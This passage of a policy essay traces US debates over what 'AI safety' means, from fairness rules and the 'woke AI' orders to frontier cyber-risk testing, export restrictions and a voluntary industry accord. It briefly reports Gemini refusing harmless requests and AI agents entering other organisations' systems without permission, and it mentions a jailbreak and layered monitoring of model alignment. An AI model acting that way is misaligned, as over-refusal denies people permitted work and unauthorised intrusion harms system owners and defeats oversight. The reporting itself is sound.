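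Haven still wanted Congress to address future harms, and her main argument was that laws against present harms would create the tools to do so. Because researchers could test generative AI, they learned that it might help design poisons. If developers had to disclose their training data, policymakers could see which material to leave out to keep a model from producing plans for chemical weapons. A law that lets officials reject a system that fails an assessment would be useful both to people who depend on elder care and to people who fear extinction.

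This argument is persuasive for general powers such as requiring tests, demanding reports and refusing a system, but less so for the tests themselves, where Yudkowsky's point about different expertise still holds.

Okezue Bell and Marc Rotenberg, two campaigners for AI regulation, made the argument less combatively in *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI*, published in The Hill, also in 2023. They thought the danger of an AI catastrophe was becoming more credible, and that Congress should legislate for present and future harms together. They blamed the division between the two camps for some of the inaction in Washington.

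### An objection to the word itself

Chen, Data & Society's policy director, was on Harris's side of the debate but objected to the speech. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) granted that bringing both camps under "safe AI" was smart politics, but argued that it limited what people could ask for. If the complaint is that a system is unsafe, the natural remedies are standards, audits and reports, and the system stays in place once it passes. Chen was more concerned about constant surveillance and the decline of workers' power, which in Chen's view are what make AI profitable.

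Auditors assessing the safety of software that times warehouse workers between tasks would check whether it times them accurately and treats different groups alike, but not whether the employer should be timing them at all.

Chen takes this precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration advanced racial equality under the heading of a "right to safety and security", which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence", chiefly by white mobs. Murakawa argues that this helped legitimise violence within the law. Policy shifted from ending violence to modernising the police, and many reformers could argue only about whether officials had followed fair procedures in searches, arrests and executions, while prisons expanded enormously.

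One parallel is not enough to show that the word caused the narrowing, since the same reformers might have ended up arguing about procedure under any other name. Haven's statement, from the same institute three weeks later, also answers part of the objection. She asked for audits and impact assessments, but she also wanted the option of not using AI at all, and said companies might sometimes have to put democratic decisions ahead of their business interests. The AI Safety Institute's record fits Chen's prediction better. In August 2024 it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the AI Now Institute took as a sign that government had agreed to regulate "in lockstep with" industry.

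### The rules that follow

Most people who hold the broad view ask for similar rules. In Harris's example of the cancelled health plan, these rules would require the insurer to write an impact assessment, a study of whom the system could harm and how, before using the algorithm. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill that Bell and Rotenberg complained Congress had not considered, would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to require such assessments for automated decisions. Once the system was running, auditors would check its decisions for errors and for differences between groups.

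Under the Blueprint, the man would have a right to know that an AI system had helped decide his case and a right to appeal to a person. In the podcast *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), Nelson compares having no appeal to pressing zero harder and harder on a telephone menu while nobody answers. If the audit revealed discrimination, a civil rights agency could enforce existing law against the insurer. Colorado's legislators included several of these measures in their 2024 law on AI discrimination.

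These duties mostly fall on whoever makes a decision about a person, and they apply however small the model is. They do little about weapons, because someone who gets a chatbot's help with a toxin has no decision to appeal, and the victims receive no notice. Wang points out that a model could be safe under SB 1047 and still breach the Blueprint's principle, or follow the Blueprint and still cause a catastrophe. One definition of safety therefore still requires two sets of rules, so the two sides are closer on how to draft laws than their argument about the word suggests.

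### Restating the case since 2025

Since January 2025, supporters of this view have faced an administration that rejects it. Nelson at first looked for common ground. In March 2025 she told the journalist Justin Hendrix, in *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy*, that the administration's concern about "ideological bias" in AI could be "a bridge" to people who had long complained of bias. She said that the two kinds of bias partly share technical causes and that nobody wants to use a tool that discriminates against them.

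By January 2026 she sounded less hopeful. In the panel discussion *One Year Later* (Data & Society, 2026), she said the administration had shut down or constrained the work of agencies that policed AI fraud, monopoly and job discrimination. But she rejected the word "deregulation", arguing that the government was intervening heavily in AI through share purchases in companies such as Intel, export controls, visas and research funding. Those decisions come without the public notice, comment periods and court review that formal rules require, so people have fewer ways to contest them. Human rights and privacy groups also objected to federal attempts to override state AI laws. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025) warned that accountability would move "further out of reach", and EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People*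 (2026) said the administration's proposals for Congress addressed none of AI's most pressing harms.

Nelson has also changed her vocabulary. In 2024 she claimed the term "AI safety" for the broad meaning. In the podcast with Caroline Green she uses it for a narrow technical subfield. She calls that subfield's work "thin alignment" and her own idea "thick alignment". She models this on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description", which means describing both what people do and the social setting in which they do it before trying to explain it.

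Her example is a chatbot that passes its safety tests because it answers the expected questions reliably, but teenagers then use it as a therapist or companion, and some are harmed. Developers following the thick approach would have expected such uses and discussed them before release. She does not expect American legislation to require this soon, so she appeals to companies' interest in their reputations and in winning over a distrustful public. This appeal is much weaker than the duties Haven wanted Congress to impose.

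In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Nelson told KALW that it was "a move in the right direction", but she had reservations because companies decide which models to hand over and the public will learn nothing about the test results, "even at a high level". In that short interview she did not ask for the tests to cover bias.

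## The case that bias and misinformation rules impose an ideology

Critics of what they call woke AI object to correcting models for bias, whereas Albergotti and Nelson disagreed about which officials should deal with a biased model. After a model's first round of training, its developers adjust it so that it avoids slurs, refuses some requests and treats groups more evenly. Each adjustment requires someone to decide what a good answer is. The critics believe that the people deciding are mostly progressives, that their adjustments push the answers in a progressive direction, and that users mistake the result for fact.

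This reverses the frame applied to the hiring tool. In this view, the harm comes from the developer's correction rather than from a history of unequal treatment, and the remedy is to remove the correction or at least publish it. Rules against bias and misinformation then seem to require developers to make the problem worse.

### What went wrong with Gemini

The critics' best example is the image generator that Google added to its chatbot, Gemini, in early February 2024. Pictures that spread later that month gave historical figures the wrong ethnicity and often played down White people or left them out, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

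Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The feature used Imagen 2, a separate model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Such models learn from captioned pictures and tend to reproduce whatever is most common in them, so without adjustment they may draw nearly every doctor as a white man. Google had tuned the Gemini feature to show a range of people when a user asked for football players, for example, or for someone walking a dog.

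Tuning like that works when the request leaves a person's appearance open. A request for a picture of the American founders does not mention race, but their race is known from the historical record, and Google's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, Gemini also became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan said Google had not wanted it to refuse pictures of any particular group.

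Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, accepted the critics' main charge. He wrote in a note to staff that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias", and promised better testing and a more careful launch process (Michigan Public, 2024).

The episode shows that correcting a model without regard to context can make it less accurate, but not that an uncorrected model would be accurate. A generator that draws only male doctors is also inaccurate. There is no accurate picture of a dog walker, so somebody has to choose whether the people drawn should match the mix in the training pictures, the user's country or the world. Leaving the model alone amounts to choosing the mix in the training pictures.

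### Safety as telling the truth

In May 2024 Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building a rival to Gemini, told an audience at the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, that AI "should not be taught to lie", even when the truth is politically incorrect. Axios said Musk was leading an effort to redefine "AI safety" as removing the guardrails that keep chatbots from producing racist or antisemitic speech. Musk regards those guardrails as censorship, and Axios pointed out that removing them is a safety measure for anyone who thinks censorship is more dangerous than hate speech.

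Some guardrails make a model assert something false, as Gemini's did in its images of the founders. Musk's objection to those is hard to fault. People who worry about loss of control also have reason to share it, because a model that has learned to give approved answers instead of its best ones is harder to check. Other guardrails only make a model decline a request. A chatbot that refuses to write an antisemitic joke isn't saying anything false, so Musk needs a separate argument about free speech to object to the refusal.

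Axios thought it naive to expect AI to settle what is true when Americans disagree about the inflation rate and the outcome of the 2020 election. A truthful chatbot can still answer both questions, because the government publishes an inflation rate and Joe Biden won the election. The difficulty is that some users will call a true answer biased, and an official who enforces truthfulness has to decide whether they are right. Musk's own record as a judge of speech is mixed. Axios noted that he had limited what users of X, his social network, could say when they criticised him or his companies.

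### Striking words from a federal framework

President Trump adopted the argument on 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order on AI. His Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

That phrase appears in the order's statement of purpose and imposes no duty on anyone. Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a policy of American "global AI dominance". An official who wanted to cancel a rule on biased algorithms therefore had to argue that it held American AI back, whether or not the rule was ideological. Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

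The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), published on 23 July 2025, makes three recommendations in a passage on free speech and "American values". The government should buy frontier language models only from developers whose systems are objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". CAISI should test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, should remove every reference to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

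That guidance is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which organisations can use voluntarily to find and reduce the risks of an AI system. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Most are technical, such as reliability, security and explainability, but one is fairness, with harmful biases managed. The effect of the instruction depends on how NIST reads it. Deleting a few named terms would leave the method intact, but if NIST treated "fair" as a reference to DEI, it would remove one of the seven characteristics and tell companies that they need not look for harmful bias.

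NIST has not shown which reading it will take. Slides from March 2026 still listed the revised framework under "Looking Ahead" (NIST, 2026). The agency's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, announced a related project on critical infrastructure in April and said only that the 2023 version "is being revised". In August 2026, more than a year after the instruction, NIST's website still carried the 2023 text, including fairness, under a notice that quoted the instruction.

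The recommendation on Chinese models progressed faster. The March slides list an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, called "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives". Checking a chatbot for Chinese Communist Party talking points is a way of looking for misinformation. The administration evidently objects to using the concept domestically, where officials may treat a citizen's opinion as a falsehood.

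### Order 14319

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on the day the plan came out. It calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI" and gives three examples without naming a company. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order cites no case in which such a model misled a federal agency.

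The order counts four things as DEI in AI:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex;
- manipulating how races or sexes appear in a model's output;
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism;
- discriminating by race or sex.

The first two items fit Gemini, and civil rights lawyers would readily accept the fourth. The item about concepts is much more doubtful. Social scientists study unconscious bias and disagree about how well it can be measured, so an accurate model has to be able to explain the idea and the evidence on both sides. "Incorporation" could mean building the concept into the model as an assumption, which would make this a rule about slant, or treating the concept as a serious one, which would make it a ban on a subject. The order doesn't specify which, and all its examples of dogma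 come from one side of American politics.

The administration was open about targeting DEI. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) lists the order alongside others that removed DEI from federal contracting, the Foreign Service and the aviation regulator. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said the order was aimed mainly at DEI, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*.

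### Memo M-26-04, step by step

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to tell agencies how to carry out the order. Its director issued the instructions three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, as memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo drops much of the order's language. It shortens Trump's phrase "ideological dogmas such as DEI" to "ideological dogmas" and, as Axios observed, uses the word "woke" only when citing the order's title. Axios thought the memo read like ordinary guidance on high-risk contracts.

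The memo covers any large language model an agency buys, whatever the use. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the memo to them where they can. Agencies need not apply it to free open-source models or to AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork. For image generators, agencies should follow the guidance "where practicable", so the memo is weaker on the kind of tool the order used as its first example.

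The model must then satisfy two principles. Truth-seeking means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means not slanting answers towards a dogma. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily find out about them. How much each principle matters depends on the job. Vought gives the example of a tool that summarises cyberattacks for a security team, where truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality.

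To check compliance, the agency has to ask every vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the system and what risks it found;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

Large AI developers already publish most of this, so meeting the minimum takes them little extra work. An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps for a chatbot that talks to the public, can ask for the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before a user types anything. It can also ask what the filters block, how the vendor tested for bias and what the scores were. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Vendors may also have to disclose any training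 done abroad and any changes made to satisfy a government other than the federal one. Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order*, takes this to include state regulations. Trump acted against state AI laws more directly in order 14365, and the Federal Trade Commission later issued its own statement about accuracy.

The agency writes these requirements into the contract as "material" terms, so the vendor's eligibility and payment depend on them. If a vendor breaks them and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract, and under Trump's order the vendor then pays the cost of taking the system out of service. New contracts had to include the terms immediately. Agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending those contracts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies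 and give staff a way to report answers that violate the requirements.

### What the Energy Department did with it

The Department of Energy issued its version, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), on 8 May, about two months after the deadline. It is a letter to contracting officers with a ready-made contract clause attached. It applies where AI is a predominant part of what the department is buying. It excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories, because the department had not worked out how to apply the policy to research.

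The clause is stricter than the order. A contractor must ensure that the system's default answers do not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user asks for a particular perspective. It must test for bias periodically and confirm every year that the system still complies. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it without charge. If the contractor misses the deadline, it may lose payment and get a bad mark on the record that agencies consult before awarding other work, and the department may switch off part of the system.

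Trump's order forbids developers to encode partisan judgments "intentionally". The Energy Department's clause also covers systems that systematically favour one side, even unintentionally. The clause comes close to applying a disparate impact standard to political viewpoints, though the same administration's budget office had removed the phrase "discriminatory effect" from its warning about AI a year earlier.

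Although the letter implements an order against DEI, it also brings back much of the fairness researchers' vocabulary. Officials must assess a system's implications for civil rights before buying it. The department defines bias as systematic prejudice or unfairness in outcomes and mentions the government's duty to serve all citizens "equitably". Contractors must look for demographic as well as ideological bias.

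### Measuring neutrality

Vought suggested testing models with prompt pairs, which the Energy Department's clause also mentions, but he did not require a particular test or set a passing score. A tester writes two requests that differ only in their political side, such as a speech for stricter gun laws and a speech against them, and compares how readily and how well the model answers each. Gao and colleagues used the same design when they changed the names on job applications, and AI companies test their own models for political bias this way.

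Prompt pairs are good at catching a model that writes one speech and refuses the other. They are much less useful for questions of fact, where equal treatment can be a mistake. If an Energy Department employee asks whether burning coal warms the planet, a truthful "yes" puts one viewpoint at a disadvantage. The clause requires both truth-seeking and neutrality without ranking them. Someone has to decide which questions have factual answers and which are matters of opinion, and the two parties often disagree about that. The contractor runs the tests, but the government approves the questions, so officials would have a large say in what counts as neutral.

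There is evidence that current models lean left. According to a Taiwanese news summary, 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), the Washington Post tested leading chatbots on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a left-leaning view 43% of the time, gave both sides 47% of the time, and never gave a right-leaning view alone. The numbers depend on which issues the newspaper chose and how it labelled the answers, but labelling alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

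The cause of the lean is harder to establish. Developers may have tuned the models that way, as the critics believe, or the lean may come from the training text. If it comes from the text, removing the developers' corrections would leave it in place, and making a model neutral would take additional correction. The Energy Department evidently expects this, since its clause lists "model or configuration adjustments" among the fixes. Critics who objected to companies adjusting their models to fit an idea of fairness would then be asking for adjustments to fit an idea of balance, which may be a better idea but is also a choice about what a model should output.

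### A buyer's choice or a content rule

The administration's critics can point to an apparent contradiction. The Action Plan says government policy must not interfere with free speech in AI, and it tells NIST to stop mentioning misinformation even in voluntary guidance. On the same day, Trump made federal contracts for AI models conditional on their output.

Defenders can cite the order itself, in which Trump wrote that federal officials should be slow to regulate how models sold to private customers work, but that they have an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. By this reasoning, an agency can refuse to buy a reference book full of errors without censoring its publisher. Vought's memo keeps to this distinction by excluding any regulation of AI outside government. The order also tells the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive, and lets vendors meet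 the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. On this reading, a company remains free to say what it likes and can sell the government a slanted model if it discloses the slant.

The reply is convincing for a chatbot that answers taxpayers' questions on the government's behalf, but less so when a company sells one model to everyone, because changes made to win a federal contract may reach all its other customers. Vendors can limit this effect by giving agencies a separately configured version, and Vought lists customisable instructions among the features an agency may ask about.

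The defence based on disclosure also depends on agencies keeping the exception for disclosed judgments. The Energy Department repeats that exception in the letter's definitions, but the clause contractors sign exempts only perspectives a user requests, so a contractor who discloses a slant would still be in breach.

A dispute with Anthropic shows how broadly the label "woke" can be applied. According to 商傳媒, Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke" because it would not give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI. He ordered agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon named it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer considered it a threat to national security. None of this happened under order 14319, and the dispute was over military use rather than slanted answers. Still, it suggests a vendor might reasonably worry about who will decide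 whether its model is neutral.

Vendors have mostly complained about vagueness and liability. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies share, published a draft AI clause on 6 March 2026 and a revised one on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The revision required contractors to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" under the two principles (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*), but exempted models embedded in common commercial products. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the revision (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

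The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others, told GSA that the draft was unworkable. It argued that language models produce probable answers rather than guaranteed facts, so no vendor can promise perfect accuracy, and asked GSA to require only "commercially reasonable efforts". The technical point is correct, although sellers also have an interest in softer terms. The Energy Department partly allows for this limit by asking for "reasonably designed processes" to promote accuracy, but its promise of neutral answers has no such qualification.

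GSA put its clause into effect around the start of October as a deviation, an approved departure from the standard purchasing rules. Some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Later that month, the Pentagon sent acquisition leaders its own guidance on the two principles (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

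Vought's memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise, but the Energy Department's letter has no end date. A later administration with different views about race, sex or the climate could keep the clause but approve different test questions.

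## The case that frontier hazards are a national security matter

In June 2025 the Trump administration took the word "safety" out of the name of the government's AI testing body but kept the testing. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* explained why the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This resembles the complaint about woke AI, that officials had used a respectable purpose as cover for controlling what models say. Lutnick chose to keep the national security work and drop what he thought it had concealed.

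CAISI stayed inside NIST. Its job was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its job also included checking foreign models for back doors, opposing burdensome regulation by other governments, and helping secure American dominance of international AI standards.

The word "demonstrable" narrowed the range of risks. A tester can show that a model writes a working exploit, but in 2025 it was much harder to show that a model would escape human control, and Lutnick did not mention that danger. An auditor can also demonstrate that a hiring tool discriminates against women, but discrimination was missing from the list because it is not a national security risk.

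MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger federal AI rules, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis moving from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since CAISI would hold companies to national security standards that were not supposed to limit them. Both readings seem right. The contradiction mattered little in practice until a company built a model that alarmed the Treasury.

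### Mythos and the banks

On 20 March 2026 the White House published proposals for AI legislation that would largely leave American companies alone so that they could outpace Chinese ones. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* calls this position accelerationist, meaning that it favors developing AI as fast as possible. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April.

Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. In one case, Anthropic's security team compromised a browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies, including Apple, Amazon and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix important software before other developers produced similar models.

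On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held an urgent meeting with the heads of the largest banks, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was financial stability rather than the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out".

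Officials had heard warnings from Anthropic before. In October 2025, as the law firm Jones Walker recalls, David Sacks called the company's safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that it was exaggerating dangers to get rules that suited it. Mythos was harder to dismiss because it threatened banks, which the Treasury was already responsible for protecting. Officials could want a bank's software repaired without holding a view on extinction or using the phrase "AI safety".

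Officials also wanted to use the model themselves. On 17 April, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that the Treasury and other agencies hoped for access, and that both sides tried to keep the company's dispute with the Pentagon out of the discussion. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to Jones Walker. Within a month of the announcement, officials were helping to decide who could use a private company's product, without any published rule for doing so.

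### The cancelled signing

Hassett suggested licensing powerful models roughly as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Officials drafted a much milder order that asked companies to share models voluntarily. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May with technology executives beside him.

The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, phoned Trump that morning and passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become licensing in practice and give China the lead. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). A source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers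 wanted", using a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead".

The leaked draft was about cybersecurity, but its opponents still treated it as a project of the safety movement. This counts against the argument that a narrow definition of safety wins over conservatives. But conservatives were divided. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

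Officials also disagreed about who should be in charge. Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

### How the June order works

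Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. Senior aides had persuaded him that he could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The text of Executive Order 14409 is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian ones, 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

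1. Officials develop a classified set of benchmarks, or standard tests, for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and choose a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. If the NSA's director decides that it does, the model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
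4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

Companies take part voluntarily. The order also bars reading this part as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The draft had allowed the government 90 days rather than 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reported that Sacks secured the shorter period, along with the voluntary framework, which some in the negotiations had wanted to make mandatory. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the shorter period the only substantive change. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that Trump also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, therefore advises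 on a testing system that other agencies run.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends with release to trusted partners, though many news reports described it as a review before public release. The order does not define "trusted partners" or set a date by which anyone else must get the model, so in principle the government and a developer could limit it to those partners indefinitely.

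The benchmarks also leave out some frontier hazards. Biden's reporting rules covered hacking, help with biological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself. Under Trump's order, a model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Much of the order concerns the government's own defences. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, and the attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Biden's order placed reporting duties on developers, whereas this one treats hackers and foreign states as the wrongdoers and developers as partners in the defence.

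In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues see some continuity with the voluntary testing commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. They also advise clients that staying out of the programme may put them at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or trusted-partner status, so participation may be less voluntary than it looks.

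### The restriction on Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, told Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to Mythos 5 and to Claude Fable 5, the version open to the public. Under the bureau's rules, sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the ban extended to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

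The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to bypass the safeguards that limit what a model will do. Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised the problem, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm knew of no earlier American use of export controls of this kind.

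Lutnick withdrew the restriction on 30 June in a letter telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. According to Bove (2026), he wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. This meant alignment with one country's interests as its government saw them, which is close to what Janet Haven had in mind when she asked whose values an aligned system would follow.

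The restriction did not formally contradict the June order, because the order's clause against licensing limits only what officials can do under the section containing it, and the bureau used separate export powers. But a developer reading the order on 2 June would hardly have expected another developer to need a licence by 12 June. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the bureau acted before the new testing process could have begun. It also mentions suspicions that Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon played a part, which allies of the administration deny.

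### A framework the public cannot read

The White House presented the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies accepted it and the administration decided not to publish it. The known details come from leaks and unnamed sources.

By those accounts, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and a mixed group of officials reviews them. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees can make only limited use of it. If that is accurate,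 the framework goes further than the June order by restricting internal use, since a company can do harm with a model it has not released.

The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A Chinese company probably wouldn't hand its model to the NSA anyway, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Nolan found open-weight developers divided over the domestic consequences. They avoid the review, but customers may come to prefer models that look government-approved.

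### The September Accord

By September the companies' own models had become part of the security problem. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, Meta had disclosed an incident during testing, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Trump nevertheless wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

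On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the name for AI that Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor also checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

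The Accord is broader than the June order. Its controls cover biological and chemical threats as well as cyberattack. Under it, companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. This last provision covers a form of loss of control, which Lutnick's list had omitted. The administration seems to have been willing to accept that danger once it looked like a security breach.

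The Accord imposes no legal duty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "self-policing". According to the Accord's text, laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

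The original text had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and met the six companies on 3 December to agree dates:

| What each company promised | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
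| Bring minimum standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee on compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company can meet the second commitment by signing a contract. No date has been set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The last commitment is only an aim. But these are specific promises from named companies, and by February anyone will be able to ask whether the companies kept them.

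### What the security frame selects and leaves out

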